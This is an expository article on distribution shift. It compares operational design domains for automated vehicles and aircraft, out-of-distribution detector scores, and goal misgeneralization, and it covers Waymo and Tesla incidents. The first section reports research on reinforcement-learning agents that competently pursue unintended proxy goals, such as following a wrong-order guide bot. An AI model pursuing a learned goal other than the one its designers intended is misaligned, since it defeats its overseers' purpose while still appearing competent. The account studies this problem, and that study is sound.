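# Operational design domains, out-of-distribution detection and goal misgeneralization as three views of distribution shift

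## Distribution shift and the three responses to it

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a machine-learning model is trained and those in which it is used. Developers collect examples, such as photographs, driving recordings or text, and adjust the model until its outputs on them are good. They then use the model in places that never quite match those examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the examples of a medical model that moves from one hospital to another and a vision system that gets a new camera and a new climate. The training distribution, P, gives the probability of each input together with its correct answer in the training data. The deployment distribution, Q, gives the same for the data the model encounters after release.

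Standard learning theory assumes that P and Q are the same, which engineers call the closed-world assumption. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, report that system developers often make this assumption. But a high score on held-out examples from P predicts the score in use only to the extent that Q resembles P. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called the assumption an "extremely brittle implicit contract", difficult to check and rarely true in practice. They worried as much that the resulting failures would be silent as about the failures themselves. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy speech, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. Some of these researchers had seen this in systems they were training.

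### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not. In symbols, P(x) differs from Q(x), while P(y | x) equals Q(y | x), where x is the input and y the correct answer. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then runs at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same after dark, but brightness and contrast have changed, and the model may have relied on both.

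In semantic shift, the content of the inputs differs in kind from the training data, for example because a new class of object appears. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a food classifier that receives a selfie. None of the classifier's categories fits a face, so it should decline to classify the image.

Covariate shift and semantic shift call for different remedies. Under covariate shift, a right answer exists and the model could in principle find it, so statisticians have long had a correction. They weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that examples resembling deployment count for more. If night images make up 1% of the training set and 20% of the images in use, each one gets a weight of 20. Amodei and colleagues point to two weaknesses in this method. The variance of the weighted estimate becomes very large, or even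 infinite, unless P and Q are close. The method also assumes that the correct answers have not changed, which can't be tested because nobody has collected labels in deployment. Weighting can't correct for semantic shift, because no weighting of food pictures will produce a category for faces.

New inputs differ from the training data in degree as well as kind. A selfie is far from a plate of pasta, but a plastic display dish in a restaurant window is close to one, and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that new classes are generally harder to detect the more they overlap in meaning with the old ones. The terms are also less settled than these definitions suggest. Zhao uses "semantic shift" for a change in some hidden nuisance factor or instruction. Many authors also recognize concept shift, in which the rule itself changes and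 the same input has a different correct answer, as when a country amends a statute that a legal assistant is asked about.

### Expected loss in deployment

A single quantity makes the three responses comparable. Write f for the trained model and ℓ(f, x) for its loss at x, a number that is larger the worse the model's output on that input. The expected loss under deployment is the average of this number over the inputs that Q supplies:

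R_Q(f) = E_{x∼Q}[ ℓ(f, x) ]

The expected loss in training, R_P(f), is the average loss of the model f over the training distribution P. Zhao writes the expected loss in deployment as R_P(f) plus a shift term, which is the change in expected loss from P to the deployment distribution. Ordinary generalization theory doesn't cover this term, because it deals with whether a model that fits its training sample will also do well on fresh examples from P.

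As an invented example, suppose every input is an image containing one pedestrian, and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. A model trained on daylight images misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night, and a tenth of the images it receives in use are taken at night. Then R_P(f) is 0.02, R_Q(f) is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048, and the shift term is the difference, 0.028. The night images account for 62.5% of the loss in use, and no test on daylight images would have revealed the higher miss rate at night.

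Without further assumptions, nothing keeps the shift term small. Let A be a set of inputs that never occur under P but sometimes occur under Q. Suppose there are two versions of the deployment problem, with yes-or-no answers that agree outside A and are opposite inside it. The training data are identical in both versions, so a learner that sees only those data must produce the same f for both. On each input in A, f is right in one version and wrong in the other. Its two error rates on A therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is at least 50%. More data from P or a bigger model would not help.

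The proof also shows three ways to intervene. One can keep inputs in A from reaching the model, which changes Q. The model, or a monitor beside it, can decline to answer when an input from A arrives. Or one can look for reasons to expect that the particular f that training produces will do the right thing on A, even though the data did not force it to. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on learning by imitation, reaches much the same conclusion from the hardness results in this area, namely that a guarantee against arbitrary shift needs either structural assumptions or a model that declines to act on some inputs.

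### What each response changes

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to operate. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) gives examples of systems that operate only on a military base, only under 25 mph or only in daylight. When a highly automated vehicle leaves its ODD, it must be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, typically a stop in a safe place. In the notation above, an ODD leaves f unchanged and restricts Q to the permitted conditions. A daylight-only rule lowers the expected loss in the invented example from 0.048 to 0.02, but it forbids a tenth of use.

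An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. An input is out-of-distribution if it was not drawn from the training distribution P. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames detection as a hypothesis test on a single sample, where the null hypothesis is that x came from P. A detector changes neither f nor Q. Rejected inputs no longer count toward the average, so the relevant loss becomes the expected loss over the inputs the detector accepts. This reduces coverage, the share of inputs that still get an answer.

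Suppose a detector rejects 80% of the night images and, by mistake, 5% of the day images. Coverage falls to 87.5%. If rejections within each group are unrelated to errors, the loss on accepted inputs is about 0.026. The daylight rule does better on both coverage and loss in this example, which is unsurprising because whoever wrote it already knew that night was the problem. A detector is useful because it might also reject inputs from conditions that nobody thought to list, such as thick smoke.

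Goal misgeneralization is a failure rather than a safeguard. A system that received correct feedback in training competently pursues an unintended goal under distribution shift. The corresponding response focuses on f itself, as researchers try to learn which goal the system has acquired and change its training so that it acquires the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) considers two settings of a model's parameters that both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others) and on accidents such as the random starting values.

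That ambiguity is common, and most of it has nothing to do with goals. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents it in medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction, where one training procedure can produce many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but very differently in deployment. In goal misgeneralization, the system also competently pursues an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues report a case in which an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order while an expert bot showed the way. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past every obstacle and received a large negative score. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, so a capability failure, in which the system stops acting competently towards any goal, would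 have led to a better score.

Shah and colleagues describe another agent whose training data, unlike the data in the proof, contained information that separated the intended goal from the proxy goal, a different goal that produces similar behavior in training. The agent still learned a goal partway towards the proxy, because pursuing the proxy had worked well enough. An input can therefore be ordinary by the standard of P and still leave the system's aim in doubt.

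### Where the three came from

Automotive engineers developed the ODD. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) traces the concept to SAE's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. SAE first issued the standard in January 2014, and its September 2016 revision made "operational design domain" the preferred term for much of what it had called "driving mode". Aviation has since adopted the idea, with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applying it to the machine-learning component inside a larger system, whereas the car industry applies it to the driving system or one of its features.

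OOD detection comes from mainstream machine learning. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang et al., 2021) dates the term to 2017 and credits it to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which appeared as a preprint in October 2016. Earlier work on anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition had closely related aims but proceeded largely in isolation, and Yang and colleagues wrote their survey partly to bring these strands into one framework.

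The third line grew out of research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Both it and the second line trace back to a June 2016 paper in which Amodei and colleagues listed robustness to distributional shift among five practical safety problems. They classed it as a problem that arises when the designer has specified the correct objective but the training data is poor or the model is inadequate. Under shift, they wanted a model to often perform well, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or request human help. Detection research took up the second requirement. Neither requirement distinguishes a model that breaks down from one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

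*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates distributional shift with an office-cleaning robot that meets a pet, an animal it never saw in training, and tries to wash it with soap. A researcher working on out-of-distribution detection would see an unfamiliar input that the robot should have flagged. A later alignment researcher might see a robot that washes competently but has learned "wash whatever is in the room" where its designers meant "clean the office". Both readings fit the example and fall under the paper's single heading, and researchers in 2016 had little reason to choose between them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, still treated distributional shift as one problem.

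The separation came in 2019, when *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* introduced "inner alignment", the problem of whether, when a trained system itself pursues an objective, that objective is the one its training rewarded. At the end of August, Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* proposed separate dimensions of robustness for a system's capabilities and its alignment. Experiments followed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which first called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

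### One problem or several

Safety engineers tend to treat the first two responses as parts of one system. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Hodge and colleagues explicitly use OOD detection to recognize when the conditions no longer hold. Alignment researchers, by contrast, tend to distinguish goal misgeneralization from other robustness problems. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective presents different risks from the robustness problems researchers usually study.

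The disagreement would disappear if an ODD could hold Q exactly equal to P. Then the shift term would be zero, a detector would have no shift to find, and a proxy goal would do no more harm in use than in training. Actual ODDs are much looser. People define them by weather, road features and traffic, while the model receives sensor data, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the two as conceptually different distributions, the second depending on the first. A system can therefore be within its ODD but far from its training data. It can also be close to its training data and still pursue the wrong goal. The open question is whether restricting conditions, rejecting unfamiliar inputs and correcting learned goals all solve one problem, so that more of one can make up for less of another, or solve different problems, each causing failures that the responses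 to the other two cannot catch.

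## How an operational design domain limits where a system runs

SAE International's J3016 defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions that a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed" for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated driving, notes that these conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Because the definition covers single features, one car can have several ODDs, such as one for motorway driving and another for parking. The definition covers only what the engineers intended, so a claim that the car is safe under those conditions needs its own evidence.

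How much an ODD matters depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the system does all the driving inside its ODD and prompts a human to take over when it can't continue. A Level 4 system that can't continue must bring the car to safety without a human. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere, so its ODD is unlimited. ISO 34503, the international standard for writing ODDs, applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*.

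ISO 34503 (2023) and an earlier British specification, PAS 1883 (2020), give engineers a shared hierarchical checklist that sorts conditions under three headings. Scenery covers the type of road, junctions, fixed structures such as bridges, and temporary ones such as roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, smoke or dust in the air, and connectivity, meaning the data and positioning signals the car relies on. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car's own speed. Designers then specify in the ODD which values they permit for each condition. Standardland's *ODD* gives an example of a feature for access-controlled freeways only, in slow traffic and fair weather, on roads with good lane markings and no construction. ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for vehicle development, describes a quite different ODD for a shuttle, which might cover fixed urban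 routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists.

### Testing, monitoring and stopping

We can treat an ODD as a set D of permitted conditions. Let c be the actual conditions around the car at a given moment, such as the road type, visibility and rain. The car should drive itself only while c is in D. But no car has direct access to c. Its software computes an estimate, ĉ, from sensors, maps and data feeds, so in practice the car can only follow the rule of driving itself while ĉ is in D.

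Testing comes first, and D determines what to test. According to ASAM, the scenarios a vehicle may encounter depend on its ODD, so a motorway system restricted to dry roads needs no tests with rain or cyclists. Even a modest ODD has too many combinations to test them all. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰, or about a million. Engineers can cover every pair of values with a few dozen well-chosen tests, but these can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as fog, darkness and a closed lane. If the tests don't support a claim of safety, the guidance from the University of York allows developers to restrict the conditions further, which makes safety easier to demonstrate but reduces the range of conditions in which the system can run.

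During driving, the software has to keep comparing ĉ with D. Some attributes are easy to monitor, such as road type, which comes from a map and the car's position, and speed, which comes from its wheels. Visibility and standing water change within seconds and need onboard sensing. A road agency may provide other information, such as a planned lane closure, hours before any camera could see the cones.

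When conditions leave D, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition. J3016 doesn't prescribe one place to stop, so a car might halt in its lane after a severe sensor failure, or drive on to a shoulder or parking space if it still can.

### A small ODD and one exit from it

The following ODD is invented, for a Level 4 robotaxi in one city. A real one would run to many pages.

| Attribute | Permitted | Source of the estimate |
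|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped streets and freeways inside the city boundary, with no construction closure on the route | Map and position, agency notices, cameras |
| Speed | Up to 65 mph on freeways and 35 mph on streets | Wheel sensors |
| Visibility | At least 150 m on freeways and 50 m on streets | Lidar (laser ranging) and cameras |
| Water | Light or moderate rain, no flooded lane | Rain sensor, forecasts, cameras |
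| Light | Day or night | No check needed |
| Connectivity | Working link to remote staff | Signal test every second |
| Traffic | Mixed traffic, but no officer directing it by hand | Cameras |

The visibility limits come from stopping distance. A car at speed v that takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. With t = 0.5 s and a = 4 m/s², that is about 120 m at 65 mph and 38 m at 35 mph, so the limits of 150 m and 50 m leave some margin. A flat list of limits is often too crude because the same fog can be acceptable on a street and unacceptable on a freeway.

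Now suppose the car is on a freeway at 65 mph as fog thickens.

1. Estimated visibility drops below 200 m, a warning level that the engineers placed above the limit. The car slows to 55 mph, at which it needs about 88 m to stop, and the planning software looks for ways off the freeway.
2. Visibility drops below 150 m, and the car is outside its ODD. The streets would still be permitted, but the next ramp is 2 km away, which is 80 seconds of driving. There is a wide shoulder 300 m ahead.
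3. The software selects the shoulder. The car turns on its hazard lights, brakes gently and pulls over, which takes about 24 seconds.
4. The car is stopped on the shoulder, in its minimal risk condition. It alerts remote staff and tells the passenger what has happened.
5. The car may set off again once visibility has stayed above 200 m for ten minutes, or someone comes to collect it. The gap between 150 m and 200 m keeps it from stopping and starting as the fog drifts.

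For those 24 seconds the car drives itself outside its ODD, in the fog that forced it to stop. An exit therefore works only if the system remains competent somewhat past the stated limit and conditions worsen slowly enough. If the car entered a fog bank with 60 m of visibility at 55 mph, it would already need more than 60 m to stop, and no choice of fallback would help.

Stopping can also cause harm. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but then started to pull over to the side of the road and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling out of traffic usually reduces risk, but the software had misinterpreted the collision, and the fallback made the injury worse.

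### Whether the conditions can be named and measured

The method assumes that engineers can name the relevant conditions in advance, that the car can measure them on the road, and that something will stop the car from driving itself when those conditions aren't met. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tested the first two assumptions on freeways in 2026.

In six events on April 11 and 19, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. According to Waymo's recall filing with the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognize the construction zones, wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began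 updating the software on 3,871 vehicles on June 16, and began resuming freeway service on June 25. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures.

The next recall notice reported at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo sent out another software update on November 6, but a few days later three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV cited three cars that had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 and another that had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles as they set up a blockade on Interstate 280 (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless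 cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*). Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

Naming the construction zones doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty, since roadworks have their own entry in the ISO and British hierarchies and "not under construction" appears in a stock example of an ODD. A designer might more easily leave out the police blockade. Officers sometimes slow all the traffic on a freeway by driving ahead of it, and a list that mentions emergency vehicles might still omit that maneuver. Every such list is finite, and only further driving can test whether it is complete.

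Detecting closures was clearly difficult, at least in Phoenix, where cars drove past posted signs. A large fleet has to detect them very reliably. If a fleet made 100,000 freeway trips a week and 1% of them met a closure, it would encounter 1,000 closures a week. Recognizing 99.9% of them would be an excellent result on a machine-learning benchmark, but a car would still enter a closed lane about once a week, which is often enough to get the fleet banned.

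The DMV's order avoided the measurement problem by setting a coarser limit. It is hard to tell from a moving car whether a lane is closed tonight, but a map shows whether a road is a freeway. Banning freeways excludes nearly every freeway construction zone, but it also rules out every ordinary freeway trip. Waymo had done something similar in the spring, after finding that its cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane, a defect it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Before a full remedy was ready, the company tightened its weather constraints and updated its maps, as NHTSA recorded in its acknowledgement of the recall. These changes kept the cars away from places where they were likely to meet floodwater.

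A condition can also persist after the system loses sight of it. Waymo issued a second recall in November over intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The officer was still directing traffic, so the actual conditions c had not changed, but the estimate ĉ may well have. A monitor that checks only what is currently visible will make this mistake whenever something blocks its view of a condition that still holds.

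Some failures don't involve the ODD's boundary. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off or the stop arm retracted. School buses are ordinary traffic in American cities, and a car that stops for one has evidently detected it. NHTSA opened a new query into the problem in November 2026, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. An ODD can help only by excluding the times and places where school buses run. The second cause in the construction-zone filing is similar. If the software recognized the closed lane but gave another hazard priority, better ODD monitoring would not have prevented the failure.

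### Whether anything enforces the limit

Tesla's Autopilot is the standard example of a system that drivers could use outside its intended conditions. Tesla designed this Level 2 system for controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In May 2016, a driver near Williston, Florida, died when a Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway without controlled access. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order changes, recommended in 2017 that manufacturers add safeguards to keep such systems within the conditions they were designed for. A similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. The board listed Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could operate among the contributing causes. It also faulted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for having no way to check whether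 manufacturers had such safeguards.

Tesla answered that ODD limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable to use it. This argument has some force for conditions that a person judges better than the car does, such as an odd road surface or a crowd leaving a stadium. It is weak for road type, which Tesla chose to leave to the driver even though the designers had named this condition and the car could look it up.

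Federal action has focused mostly on warnings. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy added alerts and checks, including extra ones for use off controlled-access highways, but it didn't confine the system to those highways. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

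*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of Tesla's more advanced self-driving feature to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. The investigation was prompted by crashes in fog and other poor visibility, in which the feature had failed to alert drivers to take over. Drivers must supervise this feature too. This arrangement assumes that the car will alert the driver when it can't handle the conditions, or that the driver will notice unaided.

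Waymo, by contrast, can stop freeway driving everywhere with one decision, largely because it owns its cars. It did so at least twice in 2026, and no customer had to install or agree to anything. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas that lost freeway service in November. Enforcing an ODD seems to depend less on how well it is written than on who can switch the system off and whether they want to.

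### What Waymo's injury figures show

The best evidence that bounded operation can be safe in practice also comes from Waymo. By the company's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo puts the rates at 0.67 such crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for the human benchmark, a difference of 841 crashes over the full distance. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%. The company bases its counts on crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data, and its method has been peer-reviewed.

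An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, though the reduction was smaller. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the study's reductions by city as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction, at 90%. The two analyses cover different mileage and may well count different crashes, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the wide gap in San Francisco suggests that the results depend a good deal on the choice of benchmark. I would put more weight on the overall finding of fewer crashes than on any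 particular percentage.

The figures support only the claim that a driving system, together with its ODD, maps and remote staff, can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where it runs. How much of the difference is due to the ODD is unknown, since Waymo doesn't run a comparison fleet without one. The ODD may also bias the comparison slightly in Waymo's favor. If Waymo suspends service in a bad storm, the benchmark still includes human drivers' crashes during that storm. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, and none of its cities in the data gets much snow.

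The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the analysis can't show whether adding freeways to the ODD was safe. A count of injury crashes also wouldn't have given warning of the November ban, because the construction-zone incidents that led to it caused no collisions. An excellent record in one set of conditions is evidence about those conditions, so each extension of the ODD needs new evidence.

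### Who decides what the ODD is

No US federal agency approves an ODD before a car goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. Tesla certified its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and put them into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the basis for that certification the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency's main tool for the Waymo failures has been the recall, which treats a car's behavior in a construction zone as a product defect.

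States can act earlier. California requires companies that want to run driverless cars to disclose their ODD and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside it, which gives the state specific limits to change. The November order added a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

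International regulations write some of these limits into law. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It permits them only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The maximum speed was 60 km/h at first and has been 130 km/h since 2023. When the system is about to leave its permitted conditions, it must prompt the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond within about ten seconds, it must stop the car. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the system to detect when it reaches the edge of its ODD. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June.

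### An ODD for one learned component

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole AI-based system works, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the conditions in which the learned component works. The applicant must trace the parameters of one to those of the other. Rain at an airport, for instance, must be translated into contrast and droplets in the images the component receives. Defining the ODD at the component level suits an aircraft in which, say, only the camera system that reads signs is learned, and engineers built and certified the rest by conventional methods.

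EASA also asks for more than a range on each parameter. The applicant has to describe how the inputs are distributed within the range. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows why this matters for a safety argument. There the ODD is a description of the model's input space X, and the probability that the model f gives a wrong answer is

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) Pr_X(x)

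where the sum runs over all inputs x in X, y is the correct answer for x, 1_f(x) is 1 if f is wrong on x and 0 otherwise, and Pr_X(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. This is the expected loss in deployment from the previous section, with a loss of 1 for every error. The model's errors alone don't determine it. The same model can meet a safety target at one airport and miss it at another that is inside the same ranges but has more fog.

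Pai works with an aircraft emergency braking system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A prior safety assessment allowed its sign-detection component a 4 in 10,000 chance of missing a sign per flight, or 2 in 10,000 per sign, since an average flight passes two. The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them.

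Invented error rates show how much the distribution matters. Suppose the component must detect a sign in at least 6 of 12 images to confirm it, and in clear air it misses the sign in 10% of images, with each miss independent of the others. It then fails to confirm about 1 sign in 20,000, well within the target. If it misses the sign in half the images in fog, it fails to confirm 39% of signs there. If 1% of signs appear in fog, the overall failure rate is about 20 times the target. The component would meet the target only if no more than about 4 signs in 10,000 appeared in fog. An ODD that permits fog without specifying how often it occurs therefore doesn't give enough information to calculate the failure rate.

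An ODD is harder to monitor when it includes a distribution. EASA wants the system to check its inputs during operation against both the ranges and the distribution. A range check, such as whether an image is bright enough, works on a single image, but a departure from the distribution usually shows up only over many images. One foggy approach is permitted and expected, while a month of them means the aircraft is operating under conditions that the safety calculation didn't cover, even though every image passed the range check.

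## How out-of-distribution detectors score inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector works from a trained model's response to each input, so it doesn't need the conditions that people list in advance for an operational design domain (ODD). Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning engineers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes two alternatives: changing how the model trains, or showing it unfamiliar data during training, a technique called outlier exposure.

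A classifier first converts an input x into a list of numbers called features, e(x). Its last layer converts the features into one number per class, called a logit, z_c. A post-hoc detector uses the features and logits as follows.

1. The classifier processes the input and produces features and logits.
2. The detector combines these into a score s(x), which should be higher for familiar inputs.
3. It compares s(x) with a threshold τ. Engineers usually set τ using held-out examples from the training distribution, so that 95% of them pass.
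4. If s(x) is above τ, the system uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise it rejects the input and might ask a person instead.

The choice of τ determines how many familiar inputs the detector rejects by mistake, but how many unfamiliar inputs get through also depends on data the engineers have never seen.

### Three scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

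p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

s_MSP(x) = max_c p(c | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digits. But the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits, so a real digit still scored higher than noise about 90% of the time.

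Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves it unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

s_energy(x) = −E(x) = T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

E(x) is the energy, and T is a constant that can be set to 1. One of their examples compares a picture from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images of animals and vehicles, with a photograph of a house number. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave the two images nearly identical softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

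The Mahalanobis score uses the features instead of the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those means. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

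s_Maha(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training examples vary little. Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The softmax score rejected 32% of the house numbers, and the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. When they slightly perturbed each input and combined Mahalanobis scores from several layers, the method rejected 96%.

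### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts apples from pears, and each input has two features. Apples have a mean of (2, 0) and pears (−2, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second, surface fuzziness, has a variance of 0.25. Fuzziness doesn't help tell the fruits apart, so the classifier ignores it and uses logits of 2e₁ for "apple" and −2e₁ for "pear", where e₁ is the first feature. The next input is a tennis ball with features (3, 1.5).

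The ball's logits are 6 and −6, so its maximum softmax probability is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁻⁶) = 0.999994. A typical apple at (2, 0) scores 0.9997. If the features follow a normal distribution, the threshold that accepts 95% of fruit is about 0.85, so the detector accepts the ball. The energy score fails in the same way, giving the ball 6.0 and the apple 4.0.

The squared Mahalanobis distance from the ball to the apple mean is (3 − 2)² / 1 + (1.5 − 0)² / 0.25 = 10. About 95% of fruit lies within a squared distance of 6, so this detector rejects the ball. It would accept an odd apple at (4, 0), whose squared distance is 4, even though that apple is further from the mean in a straight line (2.0 against 1.8 for the ball).

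The Mahalanobis score works here only because the network still represents fuzziness. If the network had lost that feature during training because it didn't help with sorting, the ball would get the score of a slightly unusual apple.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores give 1. The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95). "Positive" means in-distribution, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

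AUROC and FPR95 can make the same detector look quite different. Suppose four familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The familiar input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. But accepting at least 95% of the familiar inputs means accepting all four, which requires a threshold of 0.4. That threshold also accepts one of the two unfamiliar inputs, the one at 0.6, so FPR95 is 50%.

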